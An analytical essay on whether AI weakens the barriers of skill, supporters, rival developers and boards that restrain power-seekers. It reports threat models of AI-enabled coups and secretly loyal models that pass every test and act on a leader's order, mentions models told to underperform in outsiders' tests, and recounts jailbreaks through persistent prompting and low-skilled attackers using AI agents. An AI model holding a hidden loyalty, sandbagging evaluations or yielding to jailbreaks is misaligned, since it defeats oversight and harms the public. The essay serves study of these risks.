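Power-seekers need supporters, and many ways of taking power also require skills that few people have. A manager whose colleagues won't help has a milder form of the problem faced by a would-be dictator whose soldiers won't fire. Nobody designed these barriers to keep power-seekers out, but both have probably stopped many of them, and AI could lower both.

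### Why most plots fail

Little research measures how good power-seekers are at seizing power. Researchers know more about terrorists, who also use force to get their way, though few of them could govern if they won. *Most Terrorists Are Nitwits* (The Dish, 2010) quotes the terrorism researchers Daniel Byman and Christine Fair, who say that half of the Taliban's suicide bombers in Afghanistan killed only themselves. The bombers had not improved in five years, despite hundreds of attempts.

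But an organisation has little reason to use its most capable members for suicide attacks. In another passage that appears in Reason's *Al Qaeda's Clown College*, Byman and Fair write that jihadist leaders and recruiters can be "lethally subtle and manipulative". People who want power are more likely to recruit suicide attackers than to become them.

American data suggest that few terrorist plots fail because the plotters bungle them. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a research brief from the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Fifteen succeeded completely, and 16 went wrong, wholly or partly, because the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds. Police, relatives or members of the public stopped at least part of the plot in 82% of cases. Many of these plotters might have bungled the attack if nobody had intervened, so the share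 who were incompetent could be much higher than 16 in 121. Talking too freely is also a kind of incompetence, and 61 of the 114 plots with enough information came to light while the plotters were still telling people what they meant to do.

If lack of skill were the main obstacle, teams should do better than individuals, because they can pool what they know. In START's data, 63% of the people who acted alone, or possibly alone, had at least some success, a much higher rate than for teams. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier study with the same pattern. Someone working alone has no accomplice who might talk to the police. Loners may also choose simpler attacks, which would help them, since the successful plots included more armed assaults and the foiled ones more bombings.

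Almost anyone can fail at a hard task, whatever their motives. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 volunteers spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, trying to complete tasks modelled on virus research. Most were undergraduates, and few had much laboratory experience. Only five of the 76 who could use the internet but not large language models (LLMs) finished the core tasks, even though they had plenty of time and no need to hide what they were doing.

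A failure rate above 90% doesn't necessarily mean that a task attracts unusually incompetent people. This weakens the argument that malice and lack of ability go together. It also makes the skill barrier seem less likely to last, since AI can make a task easier even if the same people attempt it.

### How much AI helps unskilled people

The other 77 volunteers in the laboratory trial could also use the best AI models of mid-2025. Four of them (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without AI. However, the AI group got further before failing and did better than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis of the results estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

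The trial may understate how far AI can make up for a lack of practical skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 AI users as having planned correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) went on to succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had worked from a correct plan, which raises the success rate at the practical stage to 41%. The 2025 models had often given bad advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Some of the participants who received bad advice would no doubt have failed anyway, but a repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns biosecurity professionals against relying on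 attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

AI already helps people a lot with biology problems that can be solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave such problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, which suggests that the novices limited the models' performance.

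AI could reduce the skill a novice needs to commit computer crime. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set 157 people a series of hacking challenges and gave half of them AI chatbots. Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical training, though most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

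A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to publicly available AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves instead of only advising the user. The human participants had had eight hours. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, using instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking.

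Some attackers with little skill already use AI agents to do their technical work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who often gave his agents only vague orders and left the technical work to them. The agents' records contained no evidence that he made any money. They did contain his full name, which was on a CV he had asked one of the agents to improve. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (2026) reports a similar case in which the attacker left all his instructions on an open server.

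AI evidently gave both men technical skill but not much judgment. However, researchers could reconstruct these campaigns only because the attackers were careless, and more careful attackers may have gone unidentified. Organised groups are also using AI. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at Cambridge found that Boko Haram militants had used several companies' models for combat operations, weapons engineering and propaganda.

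Suppose that 1% of the people who want to do something destructive have the necessary skill, compared with 10% of everyone else. The ratio between the two groups is 0.1, so the need for skill holds back destructive people much more than others. If AI raises the two figures to 50% and 55%, the ratio becomes 0.91, and skill barely filters out destructive people, although nobody has become more malicious. The larger gains for novices in Aguirre and colleagues' trial are weak evidence of this effect.

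Ruling a country takes much more than the ability to break into a company. Heads of state and AI companies can already hire experts, so easier access to technical skill matters most for people without an organisation, including those who run open-weight models. A leader who wants more power may gain more from political advice. Forethought expects advanced AI to help with strategy, propaganda and finding weak points in constitutional safeguards, which would be useful to an ambitious politician with little political skill. None of the trials measured that kind of help.

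### What supporters want

Even a skilled ruler needs other people. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson for 80,000 Hours, observes that even someone as powerful as Vladimir Putin cannot personally collect the taxes or hold the army's guns. A ruler has to care what at least some people think, because they could help someone else replace him.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed selectorate theory, which is about how many supporters a ruler needs and how easily the ruler could replace them. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. In a democracy the coalition may be about half the voters, while in a military regime it may be a few hundred officers.

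A simplified example shows why the numbers matter. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend and a selectorate of 100,000 people. A rival offers to share the full $1 billion among a new winning coalition. But the ruler's supporters can't be sure of a place in it if they defect, because the rival could choose anyone in the selectorate. If the rival chooses at random, the ruler only has to pay supporters slightly more than they could expect from defecting.

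| Supporters the ruler needs | Share for each under the rival | A defector's chance of getting a share | Total the ruler must pay to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $20,000 | 50% | $500 million |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 1% | $10 million |
| 10 | $100 million | 0.01% | $100,000 |

Each supporter gets about $10,000 in all three cases, and the ruler keeps the rest. If he has to satisfy 50,000 people, funding roads, schools or courts that benefit everyone may be cheaper than paying each supporter individually, so he has a selfish reason to govern fairly well. A ruler who needs only ten supporters has little to restrain him except his fear of them.

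On this account, supporters favour someone who can pay them and will keep doing so. A power-seeker may do this very well, so supporters do not particularly filter out power-seekers. A large coalition mainly limits what the winner can take. If AI systems take over the work of most soldiers and officials, the ruler needs fewer supporters and that limit weakens.

### Why soldiers follow a coup

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that most soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Money and loyalty therefore don't fully explain why they obey. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains Singh's theory and says he finds it fairly compelling. Before a coup, an officer who hates the government may still defend it because he expects other officers to do so, and the plotters have to change what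 officers expect of one another.

Coup plotters seize radio stations so that they can announce that the senior generals support them. They occupy a few important buildings and wait. If nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes more believable. Some hold a meeting of senior commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, as long as the rest don't know how many of their colleagues agree with them.

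The plotter's character may matter little when an officer decides whether to join a coup. Suppose the officer loses 10 units by ending up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and a further 2 by joining a plotter they dislike. If the officer thinks the coup has probability *p* of succeeding, their expected loss is 10 × (1 − *p*) + 2 from joining and 10 × *p* from staying loyal. The officer joins if *p* is above 60%. If they had nothing against the plotter, the threshold would be 50%. A bad reputation makes the coup harder, but a convincing radio broadcast could easily raise the officer's estimate of *p* by those 10 percentage points.

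Reputation matters more at an earlier stage, when a plotter has to recruit the first few people. Those people risk their lives before they know whether anyone will follow. In a mature democracy, where soldiers expect one another to refuse, *p* starts near zero and it is hard to recruit anybody. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 coups succeeded in the second half of the 20th century, but few of them were in mature democracies.

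### AI workforces loyal to one person

Forethought's April 2025 report on coups, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a leader could do without these first recruits, and eventually without any supporters. It assumes that institutions are already using AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared.

The process could start with ordinary decisions. An army buys robots because a hostile country is doing so, or a government automates its offices to improve services. Someone then has to decide whose orders the new systems will follow. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask that military robots obey him. The designers may train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling what happens when the two conflict. In a war or an emergency, few people will want to delay deploying the robots while lawyers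 discuss the question. By the time the leader gives an illegal order, robots have replaced the soldiers who might have refused it.

A leader could stage a coup without having planned it from the beginning. Forethought points out that leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient AI systems. Colleagues trying to identify power-seekers therefore couldn't judge a leader's intentions from a request for such systems, because a cautious commander and a future dictator would ask for much the same thing.

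Once in control, the leader could replace the remaining allies with AI too. In the past, a dictator's closest supporters could always threaten to back someone else. Forethought warns that a ruler with a fully automated state might have nobody left who could make that threat.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

An AI system can also serve someone outside the chain of command while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty and thinks the head of a leading AI developer is the person most likely to create one.

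In Forethought's scenario, the chief executive of an AI company replaces research staff with AI systems that openly follow his instructions. He then tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models do the same to their successors. The company later sells models to the government and the armed forces, where they behave well in every test and do useful work, perhaps for years, until he orders them to act.

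The early steps might not break any law. In another of Forethought's examples, engineers at an AI company want the systems that will replace them to have ethical limits. Managers argue that these limits would hurt productivity, and the company settles for systems that refuse only illegal instructions. Those systems might later agree to build in a hidden loyalty, because no law forbids it.

When Forethought published the report, it thought that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult, because the work would take many people and someone would notice. Davidson made the same point to 80,000 Hours about the hundreds of people who help build a leading model. Automating the research would remove the people who might notice. Methods for finding hidden loyalties will presumably improve too, and nobody knows whether they will improve faster than methods for hiding them. But outside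 inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, and may not get to see how it trained its models.

A plotter wouldn't need every AI system to be secretly loyal. Davidson argues on AXRP that 10% of an army's AI systems would be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's theory applied to AI systems instead of officers. The plotter needs a visible force and no resistance, and a rule that tells AI systems to stay out of politics could keep them from resisting.

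### When a good reputation matters less

People who share credit, keep promises and help colleagues find it easier to attract supporters, which is partly why disagreeable people gained no advantage in Anderson and colleagues' studies. But an AI workforce doesn't resign over a broken promise or warn new recruits about the boss.

The contest model gives a rough idea of the effect. A power-seeker who values an office three times as much as an ordinary rival does, but must work twice as hard because people distrust them, has a 60% chance of winning. If AI does the work that distrustful people would have done, so that both candidates can compete equally easily, the chance rises to 75%. Over five rounds, with 5% power-seekers at the start and opponents paired at random, their share of the remaining candidates would reach about 31% with AI, compared with 12% without it. The candidates' personalities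 and desire for the office are the same in both cases.

A bad reputation will still hurt candidates to some extent as long as people make the appointment. Directors can still listen to former colleagues, and voters can still dislike a candidate. But former colleagues know less about a chief executive who has worked mostly with machines. People who resent a cruel manager may talk to a journalist or the next employer, but a manager who has spent ten years giving orders to AI systems might leave behind nobody who could do so.

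The chief executive of an AI company could become less dependent on staff while generals and presidents still need theirs. Davidson expects AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because automating it is very profitable and the people building the systems understand the job.

### Defenders, robots and refusals

One reply is that AI helps defenders as well as attackers. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that their hacking challenges had no defenders, so the results provide little evidence of what happens when the target also uses AI. A large bank can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. A town hall that puts off installing updates benefits less, and Sperisen and colleagues think novices can probably break into many neglected systems already, or will be able to soon.

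AI could also help or hinder the police. People who once needed an accomplice can ask an AI agent instead, and people without accomplices appear harder to stop, judging by START's figures. But an AI agent keeps records, and The Irish Times reports that the leading developers monitor accounts for suspicious activity. Asking a commercial model for help could therefore expose a plotter, much as confiding in an informant would. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine avoids that risk.

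Courts, legislatures, journalists and rival officials defend against a leader who is seizing power. AI would help them only if their systems were about as good as the leader's, and they might not be if a few people kept the strongest systems to themselves.

A stronger reply for now is that physical power still depends on people. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1, but the robots could not yet match people at every physical task. Society as a whole can also refuse to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

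But leaders who dismantle democracies today seldom start with soldiers. Davidson's examples are Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán. Elected leaders there weakened the checks on their power over many years, with the help of human supporters who needed some ideology or justification. AI that monitored opponents and carried out policy could let such a leader manage with fewer officials and weaker justifications, even if every police officer were still human. The need for human soldiers and police is therefore good protection against a sudden armed takeover but much weaker protection against a slow one.

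The remaining hope is that AI models will refuse, as soldiers sometimes have. Refusals do get in the way of unskilled outsiders, and half of the people using AI in Aguirre and colleagues' hacking trial met at least one. But nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' biology study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Persistent users can also get past a refusal. Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) describes thieves who stole 195 million identity records from Mexican government systems after sending Claude more than 1,000 prompts. Claude had refused at first, and OpenAI said its own models had refused other requests from the same people.

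AI models' refusals offer less protection against the people who run the companies that develop them. A general who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd has to overcome consciences they had before they joined the army, whereas the head of an AI company can influence what its models will refuse before they are deployed. If fewer people help train the models, fewer can object.

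## Do rival AI developers keep one another in check?

If the staff and models of an AI company can't restrain the person who runs it, its competitors might. This could work even if competition doesn't filter out power-seekers. Power-seekers could run every leading company, and each might still fail to take control because the others would lose by allowing it.

James Madison made the classic case for this kind of restraint in *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay urging Americans to adopt their new constitution. He assumed officeholders would want more power and thought elections alone would not control them. Each branch of government therefore needed the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who cares only about his own importance will still defend the Senate against a president, because his importance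 depends on it. Madison believed rival interests could make up for a lack of better motives in private affairs too.

Madison wanted the branches of government to be independent of one another. Each should have as little say as possible in choosing the others' members, and a president or judge whose pay depended on the legislature would be independent in name only. AI companies are not this independent of one another. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, and Google is one of its main competitors. If Anthropic opposed Google over something important, Google could put pressure on it.

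AI companies also have no power to veto one another's decisions and no right to inspect one another's models. They can build a better product, hire a rival's unhappy staff, or take evidence of a plot to the police or the press. These measures can restrain a power-seeker only if several developers are about equally strong, can find out what the others are doing, and have time to respond.

### How close the leading developers are

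The three companies with the strongest models in November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released new flagship models within ten days, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely cited index, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Claude leads only at its maximum setting, and that the leaders tie at 62 one setting lower.

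The leading developer also changes often. Using an index that combines more than 50 tests, Globaia counts 12 changes of leader since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about one every four months.

Several companies are close to the leader on some measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from March 2026, based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of it. China's DeepSeek had 1,424. These gaps imply that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. Such votes may miss differences in harder work, such as hacking or AI research. A portfolio manager told Axios in August that Elon Musk's and Meta's AI businesses had not caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026).

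Forethought predicted in April 2025 that the number of leading developers would probably shrink. Training costs were rising fast, and serving an extra customer cost little, which tends to favour a single large supplier. Governments might also merge projects for security. So far the number has not fallen. By then, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had ever led a prominent test of scientific knowledge, and the same three lead today.

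Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months since January, slightly more than the three months their organisation, Epoch AI, found in October 2025. The gap is larger in hacking, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

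### Where businesses buy their AI

Business use is also concentrated, though surveys differ on who dominates. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates how much companies spend on model APIs. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) counts how many of Ramp's business customers pay each developer. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which platform each of 162 companies mainly uses to build AI agents.

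| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of businesses paying, October 2026 (Ramp) | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given |
| Main platform for agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Judging by the spending shares, the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.5 equal-sized suppliers. However, Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, and its spending measure misses much of businesses' AI use. Open models, for example, account for only 4% of this spending but 19% of usage.

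Many businesses could switch AI developers easily because they already pay more than one. In Ramp's data, 56.8% of businesses pay for some AI product. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must pay both, which is about 70% of OpenAI's customers. These businesses could move work away from a developer they feared. But switching can be disruptive. ITPro cites a poll of 500 American executives in which 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut it off the next day. A developer whose customers depend on it that much could threaten to cut them off.

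### What rivals cannot see

These figures cover only products on sale, and developers use their new models before selling them. Forethought gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic developed by March 2024 and released in June. Axios reported in August 2026 that the leading companies had more capable unreleased models, including some they considered too sensitive to release. Outsiders don't know how far ahead those models are.

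Developers also sell some of their most dangerous capabilities only to selected customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, and Anthropic sells it mainly to organisations that pass its checks. OpenAI restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model in a similar way. These restrictions keep the capabilities from many criminals, but they also mean fewer people know what the models can do.

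Developers can't organise resistance to a rival's model if they don't know it exists. Forethought noted in 2025 that developers did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do. A leader with a secretly loyal model could also instruct it to do badly in outsiders' tests. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic news report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training curves in November and urged other developers to adopt a common measure of progress, based on how well a model predicts text. This would help companies watch one another, but it would reveal a sudden jump at a rival only if the rival reported its results honestly.

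### When a few months become a decisive lead

A four-month lead matters little while progress is steady, because the follower soon reaches the leader's current level. It could matter much more once AI research is fully automated. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after that, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates.

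gap in capability = lead in months × speed of progress

If automating AI research made progress nine times faster, a four-month lead would amount to 36 months of progress at the usual speed, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The follower would still be only four months behind on the calendar, and it might automate its own research when it reached the same point. Until then, the leader could use its more advanced models to buy or design better chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors, or sabotage the follower's training runs. If any of this worked well enough, the follower would never catch up.

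The estimate also leaves a 60% chance of less dramatic progress. At three times the usual speed, the gap would be a year's worth of progress, which rivals might survive. Forethought mentions that followers could steal the leader's model, or get close to it with much less computing power, as DeepSeek did with R1, but considers the pressures towards concentration stronger.

Governments would have less time to respond too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last century's events happening ten times as fast, which would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course. AI advisers could speed up the analysis, but officials would still have to read it, meet and agree.

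### Exclusive use inside one company

Madison thought the United States had a "double security" because the states and the federal government would control each other and each would also control itself. Similarly, rival AI companies could check one another, and a chief executive's colleagues could check the chief executive. But Forethought expects power to become concentrated in fewer AI projects, and among fewer people within each project.

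When the report appeared, many employees could use their company's strongest models, often in versions with few safeguards. As models become able to design weapons or break into secure systems, companies will have good reasons to keep them from most staff. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, perhaps to save time or reduce legal risk, and a head of state could demand it for national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either. Once AI systems do the research, human researchers would no longer need access for their jobs.

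Senior people also influence who gets computing power, which can matter as much as who gets the model. OpenAI's o1 model scored around 20% on a difficult mathematics exam with little computing power and around 80% with much more. An executive who reserved most of the company's chips could therefore have far stronger AI than a colleague using the same model. Rivals would not detect this by competing with the company, because its products might still be as good as theirs.

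### A contest with no later round

If one AI developer gained a decisive lead, its rivals would be less able to restrain it, and competition would be less likely to filter out power-seekers. The market may eventually ruin a firm whose owner wastes money pursuing power, and a board may eventually dismiss a bad chief executive, but both take time. Suppose that each power-seeker who runs an AI company has a 20% chance of losing the position each year. After ten years, 89% would be gone. If one company gained a decisive lead after two years, 64% would still be in place, and if one of them ran the leading company, nobody could remove that person.

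Frequent changes of leader are a sign of healthy competition while the contest continues. But if the contest ended suddenly, the winner might be whichever company happened to be ahead that month.

Rivals have also helped to end some of the worst regimes. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that ran things differently. A single power that dominated the world would have no rivals to conquer or outcompete it. Hadshar added that several powers might instead use AI to enforce a permanent deal dividing resources among themselves. Madison also worried about rivals combining, and thought they were less likely to do so when there were more separate interests. Three AI companies could agree on a division more easily than 30.

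### More developers or fewer

Some people conclude that there should be many developers and wide access to strong AI. Forethought wants governments to avoid merging AI projects unless this is needed to reduce other risks, and to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have the expertise to check its models. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the US government puts all frontier AI development under one man, who starts building secretly loyal systems because he fears that Pentagon officials will weaponize his technology. Screening him before his appointment might not have revealed any desire to rule.

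*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends spreading datacentres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

Others worry that rivalry makes developers hurry. In August 2026, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* compared the leading companies to racing drivers who had slowed behind a safety car. The White House was planning to vet new models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body to test models across the industry. But the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, and three months later they released their flagship models within days of one another. This suggests that any informal pause was short, though it does not show that anyone cut corners on safety. Forethought, which favours having several developers, also expects competition to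 make armed forces rush to use AI.

Wide access also carries risks, which are greatest with open-weight models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that releasing a dangerous model with open weights creates an irreversible risk of misuse. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders have some time to prepare before open-weight models catch up with the most advanced models. For example, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and defenders can try to fix such flaws before attackers have a comparable model. But AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking ability had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

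In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, who runs the open-model platform Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The best number of developers depends partly on whether one developer with a power-seeker in charge could cause a disaster alone. Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of having a power-seeker in charge. The table shows the chance of a disaster under three assumptions.

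| Assumption | 1 developer | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer not run by a power-seeker can stop the rest | 10% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| One developer gains a decisive lead by chance | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any power-seeker can do the damage alone | 10% | 27% | 65% |

Taking over a large country is probably closest to the top row today, since a developer that tried it would face a government, an army and competitors with similar AI. Releasing a plague is closer to the bottom row. Rapid automation of AI research could move a takeover from the top row to the middle one, where extra developers no longer help. In that case, the 10% figure would be too low if power-seekers raced harder than everyone else.

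A country can also limit how many companies develop AI without restricting its use to their executives. It could allow only three developers, for example, and require them to give courts, legislators and auditors access to the same models the companies use, without letting anyone download them. This would give few criminals access, but the government would have to be strong enough to make the companies share. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies might prevent a coup by a company while making it easier for officials to abuse their power. Madison described the same difficulty in 1788, when he wrote that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also be obliged to control itself.

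## Have boards, courts and customers disciplined AI companies?

AI companies face other checks besides governments. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, courts can order a company to change, and customers can switch to a competitor. Disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic have tested all three. Nobody has shown that anyone involved was a power-seeker, so we can't tell from these disputes how often power-seekers get past these checks. But the disputes do provide some evidence of whether directors, judges and customers can act against an AI company's leaders, which they would need to do to stop a power-seeker.

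### The founders' quarrel over control

The founders of OpenAI set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, partly to keep any one company or person from controlling advanced AI. By 2017 they were planning a for-profit arm that could raise more money, but they could not agree on who would control it. That September, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sent Elon Musk and Sam Altman an email that later became public through a lawsuit. They reminded Musk of his fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could use AI to become a dictator, and warned that the structure Musk wanted would let him do the same if he chose. Musk had said he would control the company at first but that this would change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

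In early 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary of OpenAI or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year.

Colleagues can evidently turn down a proposal like this, whatever the motives behind it, while an organisation is small and still needs them. But their refusal applied to only one organisation, and Musk founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

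### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's directors had more legal freedom to dismiss a chief executive than most boards do. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this arrangement. In November 2023 they used that freedom to dismiss him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them but giving the public few details.

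Altman returned to OpenAI five days after the board removed him. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed him, and almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Venture capitalists also pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. A law firm hired by OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the old board had lost trust in Altman, but that his conduct had not required it to remove him.

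The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft and the staff had what the company needed to keep going. This fits the theory that leaders survive by keeping their supporters. It also complicates the hope that employees will restrain a chief executive by refusing to cooperate, since here they refused to cooperate with the directors instead. They may have been right to, because a few directors had put the company at risk without much explanation. But many employees also held valuable shares, and nobody can tell how much that influenced them.

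If AI systems did most of OpenAI's research, its human staff would have less power to bring back a dismissed chief executive or to help a board remove one who refused to leave.

### The trial that did not reach the merits

Musk asked a court to do what the board had failed to do. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by moving OpenAI's work into a for-profit company. He wanted the court to undo the change and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Altman and OpenAI answered that Musk had donated his money rather than invested it, and that he had known about the for-profit plans and hadn't objected.

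At the three-week trial in Oakland, California, two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, described him as telling one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman said in court that he had not seen this testimony and that he considered himself honest. OpenAI called the lawsuit sour grapes and an attempt to help its competitor xAI.

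On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They found that any harm to him had happened before cut-off dates that ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Nobody ruled on whether Musk's accusations were true, according to Mondaq's *When Timing Controls The Outcome*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The appeal already before that court in the summer was a separate one from xAI. A lower court had twice dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets about datacentres. OpenAI has countersued, alleging harassment.

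The case shows how hard it is to remove the head of an AI company through a private lawsuit. Someone with a legal claim has to notice the problem, sue in time and pay for years of litigation, which few people can afford as easily as a billionaire with a competing business. Gonzalez Rogers was also reluctant to undo the work of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had negotiated with OpenAI over its conversion. Public officials can act without having lost money themselves. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

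The trial did reveal emails and sworn testimony that would otherwise have stayed private, which can help directors, investors and job applicants choose whom to work with. Soon after the verdict, though, OpenAI was still valued at $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Whether shareholders could remove the leaders

Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote to replace its directors with people willing to dismiss the chief executive. Investors in the leading AI developers mostly cannot do this.

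When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company. Outside investors therefore cannot vote Altman out. The foundation could replace directors who refused to dismiss him, but nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, so they would largely have been reviewing their own decisions.

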